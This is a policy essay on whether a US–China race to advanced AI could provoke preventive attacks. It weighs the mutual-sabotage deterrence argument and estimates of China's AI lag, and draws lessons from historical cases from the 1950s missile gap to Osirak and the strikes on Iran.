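Delaney assigned numbers to several of these beliefs together to test the theory behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that the threat of sabotage should deter any bid for AI dominance. For simplicity, he made the United States the leader and China the attacker, though he thinks similar reasoning would apply with the roles reversed. His argument has three premises, each of which assumes the earlier ones are true.

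| Premise | Reasons for | Reasons against | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | A small lead could grow quickly once AI automates AI research; Chinese intelligence can follow American progress; a superintelligence that escaped American control would threaten China too | Nuclear weapons may still protect China; the effects of a new technology are hard to predict | About 70% |
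| China then attacks, and delays American development by at least six months | China would not trust American promises; states take great risks to keep their sovereignty | China may fear retaliation or expect to catch up; there is no clear moment to act; strikes on civilian AI would break with established practice | About 60% |
| The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance; China might limit its own AI in return | American developers might work around the damage; Washington might think China was bluffing; hawks might win the argument | About 60% |

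Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent, Delaney's estimate of the chance that sabotage or the threat of it would hold the United States back. The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance that China attacks with some success, and about a 17 per cent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. The attacks he considers start with hacking and deniable sabotage and include missiles and nuclear weapons only at the far end, so these are not probabilities of war. They are also one researcher's guesses. Lowering the first estimate from 70 to 30 per cent would cut the 25 per cent to about 11, and a reader of Fearon's essay might think even 30 too high.

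### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

Burdette and Demelash are less worried about the overall danger. In a working paper posted on 2 May 2025, they judged a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than a war to prevent one, but thought both unlikely.

The six beliefs help explain that ranking. A state that already has AGI rates its chances of success higher and, unlike a state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly, doesn't have to predict what AGI can do. The state trying to prevent a monopoly has more to fear, so the ranking holds only if confidence in success influences leaders more than fear does.

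The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the finding but words it differently. In the working paper, preventive *war* was more likely to occur to preserve a monopoly. In the RAND version, war is still unlikely, but preventive *attacks* are more likely to occur for that purpose, and the three scenarios concern "preventive military action". A single act of sabotage that met no armed response would be an attack but hardly a war. The new wording leaves room for attacks to be much more common than wars, which fits a technology that an enemy can damage without firing a missile.

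### The argument for racing

Many Americans who believe that AGI would bring dominance conclude that their country must develop it first. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended racing to AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for such a race rests on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, care above all about survival and understand what superintelligence would mean.

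If both assumptions are true, a race is very dangerous. Americans who would find losing intolerable must expect the Chinese government to feel the same way, which would give it good reason to stop the American project by force. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and none helps much. China might not realise what was at stake, but that contradicts the second assumption. The project might stay secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. Or China might believe it could win, but then the race would be close and the United States could not count on winning.

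This is a good argument against someone who holds both assumptions. It is much weaker evidence about how likely war is, because Katzke and Futerman adopt the assumptions only for the sake of argument. A reader persuaded by Fearon would reject the first assumption, and with it the cases for racing and for attacking. A rational government that found a rival's victory intolerable would still compare it with the war needed to prevent it, and might decide to live with the prospect because war would be worse.

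They conclude that two governments that held these assumptions would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if each expected the other to. The same beliefs could therefore support an agreement or an attack, depending on whether each side could check what the other was doing.

### What Beijing appears to believe

China is the attacker in most of these arguments, but Western writers have made nearly all of them. Chinese official documents treat AI as a source of national power. The State Council's 2017 AI development plan calls AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition, and aims to build a first-mover advantage. The government's 2019 defence white paper says that "intelligent warfare" is on the horizon. Neither document claims that the first country to cross some threshold would dominate all the others.

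Some Chinese scientists doubt that present methods will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has long criticised large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, as a route to it. Delaney thinks such doubts are more common among influential people in China than in the United States. Even so, in 2023 Zhu urged the government to give AGI the sort of priority it had once given to nuclear weapons and satellites.

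Such scepticism would make a Chinese attack less likely for now, since a government has little reason to bomb a project it expects to fail. But it could also increase the danger later. If large language models did lead to superintelligence, China might have put its effort into other designs and find out late that it was losing. A change that had looked gradual would then seem dangerously sudden.

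Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to copy it quickly and put it to better use. In that case, an attack could be counterproductive, and they would prioritize espionage. They might also doubt that the U.S. government could effectively control AGI that a private company had built.

One strand of Chinese thinking suggests that Beijing would be more alarmed. According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists stress "asymmetric strategic stability", in which peace between unequal powers depends on each remaining vulnerable to the other. An American system that seemed likely to neutralise China's nuclear forces would threaten this mutual vulnerability. Beijing could tolerate American superiority in chatbots, coding or even economic growth but react strongly to AI that tracked its missile submarines.

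Judging by public statements, the belief that AGI will arrive suddenly and be decisive is more common in Washington than in Beijing. If private views match, the American government may be more likely than the Chinese government to consider an attack after discovering that it was behind.

### Telling leaders that AI matters

This creates a dilemma for people who advise governments, which Clark describes as a trap. They can explain fully how powerful AI may become, which could make an attack more likely, or they can say little and hope that the technology proves stabilising when it arrives. In his summary of the RAND finding, a state is more likely to attack if it is in the lead and believes the technology is immensely powerful.

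There is a little evidence that such beliefs affect the advice people give. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. A more aggressive response need not mean an attack, and people in an exercise do not have to live with the result. Bypassing the usual procedures is still a bad sign, because they give diplomats and sceptical analysts a chance to question an estimate before a leader acts on it.

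Saying little is also risky. In the same volume as Fearon, Sarah Kreps argues that instability comes mainly from a long period in which states do not know what their rivals can do. She thinks a faster and more open race could reduce miscalculation by giving everyone similar expectations. Brundage disagrees about speed, which he thinks pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Advisers also cannot keep the subject quiet while AI companies announce their ambitions in public.

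The risk of an attack depends heavily on what leaders are told about AI. A briefing on the power of AGI that leaves out Fearon's points about submarines and factories would make an attack look both more necessary and safer than it is. Warnings that humans could lose control of superintelligence are harder to judge, because they might persuade Washington to slow down but would also give Beijing a reason to stop an American project even if it trusted American intentions. Delaney recommends making the risks of AI more salient to the American government whatever one thinks of sabotage. He also suggests making China more concerned about a race to superintelligence, but only if one would rather see sabotage hold back the race than see the United States win it.

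## How well a state can judge its rival's lead

A leader who believes that AI will be decisive still has to find out how far ahead the rival is. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. But these estimates cover models that outsiders can test, and a government considering an attack would worry most about models that outsiders can't test.

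### The gap in months

On 29 May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained program, so anyone can download and run it, while a closed model stays on the developer's servers. Epoch combines many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model scored no higher.

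Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as level with an older leader if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and if Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score, the lag would have been six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

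In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* that these models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months before it. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The simulated networks have no active defenders, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about anything other than cyber capabilities.

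More recent figures are at the upper end of this range or above it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 16 October finding that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 27 November that the lag could reach nine months as the United States tightens chip controls and cracks down on distillation. These figures come from different tests, so they don't prove that the gap widened during 2026.

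### Why these figures do not measure a national lead

Epoch's May estimate and AISI's July estimate both compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. This made little difference in the spring of 2026, because the strongest open models were Chinese and one of them, Kimi K2.6, scored higher than Qwen 3.6 Plus, a closed model from the Chinese company Alibaba. But if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the gap between open and closed models would grow even if China were catching up.

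Epoch AI has compared the two countries directly, using data up to December 2025. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a lag that ranged from four to fourteen months. This comparison is closer to what a government wants to know, but it covers only models with enough public test results. Epoch notes that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable systems, and that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Both would make the true gap larger than the estimate.

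None of this measures a military lead, which also depends on how well armed forces adopt AI. Even a model six months behind can be dangerous. Epoch researchers found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

The estimated lead in months also depends on how the analyst handles the intervals between releases. A Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, by scaling01, explains that an analyst can measure from the American model just above, from the one just below, or from a smooth line drawn through all the American scores, and that each method gives a different estimate.

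### The gap in per cent

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published on 9 October by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing a fall from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June. Stanford University's AI Index put the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to MeriTalk.

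The Stanford figure compares scores on Arena, a site where people see two models' answers and vote for the better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the scores as 1,503 for the American model and 1,464 for the Chinese one. On the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. The percentage gap between the scores has little meaning because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would leave the votes unchanged but cut the gap to 1.6 per cent.

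A small percentage and a lag of several months can describe the same gap. Epoch's 8-point gap is about 5 per cent of GPT-5.5's score. A Chinese official can cite the percentage to show success, and an American can cite the months to show that the lead is safe.

### What an outsider can and cannot see

Computing power is the most visible part of an AI programme. Large data centres appear in satellite photographs and need a great deal of electricity, and their owners often announce them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that one $500 billion American project has 0.3 gigawatts running in Abilene, Texas, and six more sites under construction, with more than 9 gigawatts expected by 2029.

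Even estimates of computing capacity differ widely. Segal's figures for May 2025 imply that the United States had five times China's AI computing capacity, while 80,000 Hours gives a ratio of roughly sixteen to one. The estimates may cover different things and different dates. Ahmed reports that Chinese companies also rent computing power elsewhere in Asia, so a count of data centers in China would miss some of what they use.

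A rival's electricity supply is easy to measure, but it is hard to tell from it how far ahead the rival is in AI. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Spare power is of limited use for AI without advanced chips.

Records of legal chip sales omit smuggled chips, and American prosecutors recently announced a case involving $2.5 billion worth, according to AEI. Chinese policy can also mislead. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told TIME that Beijing has reason to look as if it is blocking American chips, partly to make Washington think China doesn't need them.

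A state cannot tell how good a rival's models are just by knowing how many chips it has. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two leading Chinese developers combined, yet the best Chinese models remained only months behind. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America's computing advantage should give it a lead of about thirteen months and that distillation closes roughly half of that gap. The calculation is rough and reported second-hand, but it suggests how far off an estimate based only on chips could be.

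Outsiders can test released models thoroughly, especially open ones. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated it together. The Decoder reported that it did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. CAISI had already found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

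Unreleased models and training methods are much harder to judge. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and, by its own account, cost only $6 million to train. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Investors with a lot of money at stake had not expected a little-known company to build such a capable model with so few chips.

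A rival's military use of AI is even harder to judge. *Artificial Eyes*, a study of AI in Chinese military intelligence by the security company Recorded Future, draws on procurement records, patents, academic papers and military media, but cautions that these sources do not necessarily represent official policy. A patent or purchase order shows that somebody wanted a system, but not that soldiers use it or that it works. The study also warns that generative AI can make open sources less useful for intelligence, and that Chinese counterintelligence could use it for this purpose.

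Governments also have spies and intercepted messages, so they probably know more than researchers do. The American and Chinese governments may lack different information. The United States can download China's open models and test them, but it may know little about how the Chinese military uses them. China can read American companies' announcements, but the models it would most fear might not be public. These gaps would weaken a threat of sabotage that depends on noticing a rival's progress, or an agreement that depends on monitoring.

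### The missile gap

The United States has badly misjudged a rival's lead before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1962. Many Americans came to believe that there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor.

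The forecasts described what Soviet factories could produce if the government chose to build missiles as fast as possible. Instead, the government deployed very few of its first missile, which was huge and slow to fuel, while its engineers worked on better ones.

American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 and found little sign of a large missile force. Air Force officers could still argue that the missiles were in places the planes had not covered. The flights over Soviet territory stopped in May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2.

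Several groups gained from the error. The Air Force, which made the highest estimates, wanted more bombers and missiles, and manufacturers wanted to build them. Democrats, including John F. Kennedy in his 1960 presidential campaign, accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the country fall behind. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed but did not want to reveal the secret intelligence behind his doubt. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gained too. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the American alarm made the boast more believable.

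Satellite photographs settled the argument over the size of the Soviet missile force. In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from its Corona spy satellites, and that one mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. After another year of photographs, the intelligence agencies were convinced, and in September 1961 they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Most later accounts put the actual number of operational missiles at about four, far fewer than the United States had.

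A president who trusted the 1958 forecast could have used the reasoning behind preventive war to justify an attack in 1959, while the odds were still good, to stop a shift in power that was not coming. Eisenhower did not attack. In October 1961 the Pentagon publicly corrected the record by announcing how far ahead the United States was. This exposed Khrushchev's bluff, and some historians think it helped persuade him to put missiles in Cuba the next year.

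A similar mistake about AI would be harder to correct. Analysts could count launch pads in a photograph and be fairly sure what they were for. A photograph of a data centre shows its size and cooling equipment, but not whether the computers inside are training a new model or serving an online shop.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

AI can also make intelligence worse. On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false, AI-linked intelligence report. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. The incident concerned the ship's cargo, not a lead in AI.

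In the spring, during the American war with Iran, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which gives the fullest account of CNN's story. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. The Hindustan Times and NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* both report that military aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the mistake and called off the operation.

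One source told CNN that the report had "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since China could have responded to a boarding with only a protest. According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which AI tool the analyst had used. US Central Command did not immediately comment.

If the account is right, an unsupported claim seemed more credible partly because it arrived in the usual format. Officials still caught the mistake in time, and a boarding party could have checked the claim by opening the containers. A report that a rival had secretly trained a far superior model would be much harder to check, and its readers might believe they had only weeks to act.

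### Whether people exaggerate the race

Critics think interests like those behind the missile gap are also behind today's talk of an AI race. Transformer traces how technology companies have used fear of China to seek contracts or avoid regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale received a $249 million defence contract in 2022.

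A contract does not prove that a warning was insincere, and Transformer accepts that some people who give such warnings have legitimate concerns. It also discloses that its main funder has funded some research organisations that helped shape American policy on China.

Officials use similar language. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told a hearing that the United States must keep "a decisive lead". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said that America was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". His figure is close to the published measurements. Those measurements cannot support the further claim that losing six months would be a disaster, which depends on the disputed beliefs about sudden and lasting dominance.

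Qian, a researcher at the British research organisation GovAI, argues that Americans often treat Chinese ambitions as achievements and resources as usable capabilities. For example, of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, but people cite a few prominent researchers who returned to China. The missile forecasters made much the same mistake when they used what Soviet factories could build to predict what the factories would build.

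The opposing case is that a six-month lead is short and depends partly on what the United States does to protect it. CNAS (2026) calls distillation a strategic vulnerability because it works even when American companies keep their weights secure. Kyle Chan, who testified to Congress in April 2026, thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress and says Chinese laboratories have also made real innovations that American researchers recognise.

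Both points are reasons for the United States to expect China to stay close, but only Chan's is a reason to think China might move ahead. A company that learns mainly by copying a rival's models can narrow the gap without gaining a way to overtake.

Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped distillation and closed loopholes in the chip controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in those measures because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones.

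Measuring AI leads more accurately would help a government that wrongly feared its rival was ahead, but it would be less useful to a government that could not decide how large a lead it needed. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be before it could safely slow down, nobody had a clear answer.

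## What earlier arms races and preventive attacks show

Governments have often feared that a rival was about to become too strong, and several have considered attacking first. Historians can compare what those governments expected with what happened. Political scientists have also tried to count how often arms races, in which two rivals rapidly build up their forces at the same time, end in war.

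### Whether arms races lead to war

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, looked at 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. For each dispute he multiplied the rates at which the two sides had been expanding their militaries, so the result was high only if both were arming fast. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

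Critics objected that Wallace treated each pair of opponents in the two world wars as a separate case, although Germany's disputes with Russia, France and Britain in 1914 were linked. In 1983 Paul Diehl, a political scientist, counted again. He combined linked disputes and recognised an arms race only if both countries had raised military spending by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. On this count, 3 of the 12 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, and 10 of the 13 wars in his sample were not preceded by one.

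In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tested the link between arms races and war using several measures of an arms race and several lists of disputes. The link was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. She also found that many arms races that seemed to have ended peacefully were followed within five years by war between the same countries. In later work, she found the link before the Second World War but not after it, a difference that nuclear weapons may explain.

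This link does not establish that arming causes war. Two countries that expect to fight will both buy weapons, so their quarrel may explain both the arms race and the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked for tests that could show whether the connection was direct, indirect or spurious. Sample (1998), in *Furthering the Investigation into the Effects of Arms Buildups*, accepted much of their argument. Wallace himself claimed only that arms races were at least a useful early warning of war.

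The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in a 1958 essay, which reappeared in the Federation of American Scientists' *End of the Arms Race* (1987), that races in numbers of weapons were more likely to end in war than races in quality, because each new technology gives the side that is behind a fresh start. Competition over AI is mostly a race in quality. But people who expect AI to improve itself expect the first state that builds such AI to keep its advantage. If they are right, Huntington's reason for optimism would not apply.

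The high figures from before 1945 are therefore a poor guide to the odds of war between two nuclear powers. They also don't explain why each war began, which requires studying individual cases.

### Germany in 1914

In 1914 German generals believed that Russia was gaining strength relative to Germany. Russia had a programme to add nearly half a million men to its peacetime army by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would bring those men to the German border faster. Germany planned to use most of its army to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east, which would not work if the Russians arrived first.

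Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and the sooner it came the better. The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later wrote that Moltke urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a preventive war before Russia finished rearming in two or three years, and that he refused.

Historians disagree about how much the fear of Russia's growing power mattered in July 1914, when Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia even at the risk of war with Russia. Fritz Fischer argued from 1961 that German leaders wanted to expand and used the crisis to do so. On his account, the expected completion of Russia's military buildup in 1917 helps explain the timing of their actions more than their aims. The political scientist Dale Copeland considers the fear of Russian growth the main cause. Jack Levy thinks German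 leaders would have preferred a small war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and accepted the risk of a larger one partly because they hoped Britain would stay out. Other historians divide the blame among several governments.

Part of the trouble is that much of the evidence comes from memoirs and conversations after the war began, when the people involved had reputations to protect. Scholars still argue over whether Kurt Riezler, the German chancellor's assistant, rewrote parts of his diary for July 1914.

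The preventive explanation must also account for why Germany did not attack in 1905, when its chances were much better than in 1914 because Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. The theory can partly explain this, because attacking is worthwhile when a large shift in power is close, and none was close in 1905. But in 1914 Germany also had an ally determined to fight. Fearon's view, that fear of the future made Berlin more willing to take risks that had other causes, is probably the most defensible.

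If so, a government that would never start a war over AI alone might still act more recklessly in a crisis over Taiwan because it expected its position to worsen soon.

### American arguments about the Soviet bomb, 1945–54

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until August 1949. American planners knew this would not last, and the idea of attacking the Soviet Union before it could strike American cities became widespread. The military historian Gentile notes that leaders were often cryptic about the idea because it went against a strong American ideal of never striking first.

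Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), the best-known study of the subject, found that American officials took preventive war more seriously, and for longer, than historians had assumed. The asset in the title was American nuclear superiority. Some officials discussed preventive war in public. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, gave a speech that proposed starting a war to win peace, and the government disowned it. A few days later the air force suspended the head of its Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, for talking to a reporter about bombing Soviet nuclear sites.

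The strongest argument against an attack was that it would probably fail. According to the historian Holloway, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft to deliver them, but the Soviet army could still have overrun much of western Europe.

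NSC-68, the April 1950 strategy paper that called for a large American military build-up, rejected preventive war on similar grounds and also called it morally repugnant. Paul Nitze, who led the drafting, nevertheless thought the prospect of war "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn, according to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*.

American officials considered preventive war again when both sides were developing hydrogen bombs. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested considering whether to bring on a war before the Soviet threat grew too large. President Eisenhower opposed this. He doubted that victory would be worth having if it left the United States responsible for a ruined country stretching from the Elbe to the Pacific. A policy paper at the end of that year formally ruled out preventive war.

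Three things therefore counted against an attack: it might not work, it would expose Europe to invasion, and many Americans thought it wrong. Nobody can say exactly how much each one mattered. The military doubts probably mattered more in 1949 and 1950, when the American arsenal was small. By 1954 the United States could have done far more damage, so Eisenhower's doubts about what would follow an attack mattered more.

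Trachtenberg adds that the changing balance still affected policy. American leaders were cautious in the winter of 1950–51, when they felt weak, and took a harder line by 1953, after their own build-up and before the Soviets could match it. Unlike the later alarm over the missile gap, the forecast that the Soviet Union would gain the ability to destroy American cities was largely correct. The two countries then lived with that for decades, which some advocates of preventive war had thought impossible.

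### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

One adviser recalled that President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs his administration's response from declassified documents. William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, remembered Kennedy asking whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear plants, since there were only a couple of them.

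McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that this had been talk rather than real planning. But Burr and Richelson found that officials had drawn up contingency plans for air attacks, and that Bundy himself had held secret talks with the government in Taiwan, whose commandos might have raided the sites. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists using tactical nuclear weapons among the options.

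Kennedy wanted the Soviet Union as a partner against China's nuclear programme. Moscow had helped the programme until 1959 and then fallen out with Beijing. Kennedy raised the matter with Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, without success. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests, to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Historians dispute whether "action" meant force. Either way, Khrushchev was not interested.

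In 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department official, made the first careful analysis of what a Chinese nuclear bomb would change. He concluded that it would not seriously threaten American interests or change the balance of power in East Asia, because the United States could still devastate China and China could not do the same in return. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) reports that the study found no need to change existing policy and that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, received it well. According to the National Security Archive, a research centre in Washington that publishes declassified documents, the study described a Chinese bomb as useful to Beijing for deterring attacks on Chinese territory.

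Robert Johnson also thought that bombing would at best put the plants out of action for perhaps four or five years, and that acting without Moscow would do serious political damage. Bundy was still drawn to the idea. But by September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson was campaigning for election and wanted no confrontation. His advisers agreed that they preferred a Chinese test to an unprovoked attack. Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador once more, without success, and China tested its bomb on 16 October.

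The bomb used uranium, but American analysts had expected plutonium and so misjudged which plants mattered most. An attack based on their estimates might have done a lot of damage without preventing the first test.

The president had reasons not to attack besides the calm study, which the title in The Diplomat credits with the decision. He had no partner, poor intelligence and an election to win, and any of these might have been enough. The study's clearest effect was to weaken the assumption that a Chinese bomb was intolerable, which had led officials to look for military options.

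### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

Five years later the Soviet government considered an attack on the same programme. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on an island in the Ussuri river, and more fighting followed. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear installations. Soviet officials sounded out other governments too.

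Nixon had already told his advisers that the United States should not let the Soviet Union crush China. American officials then let reporters know about the Soviet questions and said publicly that a war would worry them. Soviet prime minister Alexei Kosygin met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport in September, and border talks opened on 20 October. China's leaders were frightened enough to leave the capital that month.

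Fuhrmann says that Moscow "seriously contemplated" a strike. Some historians think the Soviets mainly wanted to scare China into negotiating, and the public hints in Soviet-connected articles that autumn fit this reading. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the Politburo was divided and that some officers doubted a limited strike would settle anything. He also wrote that a warning about the American reaction weighed against attacking. His is one account, written years later, and much of the Soviet record remains closed.

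China had a small number of nuclear weapons by then and an enormous army, so Moscow risked nuclear retaliation as well as a long land war. Moscow also had less reason to carry out its threat once China agreed to talk. Beijing agreed partly because it believed an attack was possible, which suggests that threats can produce talks. But the threats also led China to put its forces on alert, and a false alarm that month could have been very dangerous.

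### Osirak and its effects

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Iran had bombed it the previous September, soon after Iraq invaded Iran, causing only minor damage. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, was responsible for inspecting it. Fuhrmann counts ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian among those killed in the Israeli raid. The Security Council condemned the raid, and Iraq did not strike back.

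For years many people treated the destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor as the model of a successful preventive attack, because Iraq did not have a bomb when it went to war with an American-led coalition in 1991. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, still holds that attacks on reactors in Iraq and Syria delayed those countries' nuclear programmes for much longer than technical problems would have.

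In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer concluded from new Iraqi sources that Iraq had no dedicated weapons programme before the raid, though it was developing technology that could have given it the option of a bomb. The raid led Saddam Hussein to start a weapons programme in secret. It also forced his scientists to take a slower and harder route, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium in a reactor. They wasted a lot of time and money, but after ten years Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

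In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that the Osiraq reactor was much of a danger. It was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt to misuse it.

The two sides disagree about what Iraq would have done without the raid. The raid closed off Saddam's easiest route to a bomb if he would have sought one anyway, but pushed him into seeking one if he had been content to keep the option open. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence about when the secret programme began favours the second view, although it does not show what Saddam would have decided in 1985, in the middle of a war with Iran.

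The Gulf War, rather than the raid, stopped the later programme, and Saddam brought on that war by invading Kuwait. Even in that war, American aircraft missed some facilities because nobody in Washington knew they existed, and UN inspectors had to find and dismantle much of what remained. The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that an attack can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

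Syria is a better example for supporters of preventive strikes. Israel bombed a reactor there in September 2007, before it started operating. Syria bulldozed the site and is not known to have started a comparable programme since. But Syria had relied on North Korean help and soon fell into civil war, and those circumstances may explain the outcome better than the bombing does.

### The strikes on Iran, 2025 and 2026

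Messmer (2024), in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme*, used Osirak to warn of miscalculation. Israel attacked Iran anyway on 13 June 2025. The United States joined in and bombed nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and the fighting lasted 12 days. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States began a much larger war against Iran, which President Trump said was largely meant to stop it from building a nuclear weapon.

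These attacks were preventive. Iran had no nuclear weapon, and the IAEA said it had no credible evidence of a coordinated effort to build one, according to The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026). Israel and the United States argued that Iran was getting too close. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, meaning that 60 per cent of it was the isotope needed for a bomb. Weapons usually need about 90 per cent. If enriched further, the stockpile would be enough for ten bombs.

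The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants then known to be operating. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged facilities, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026).

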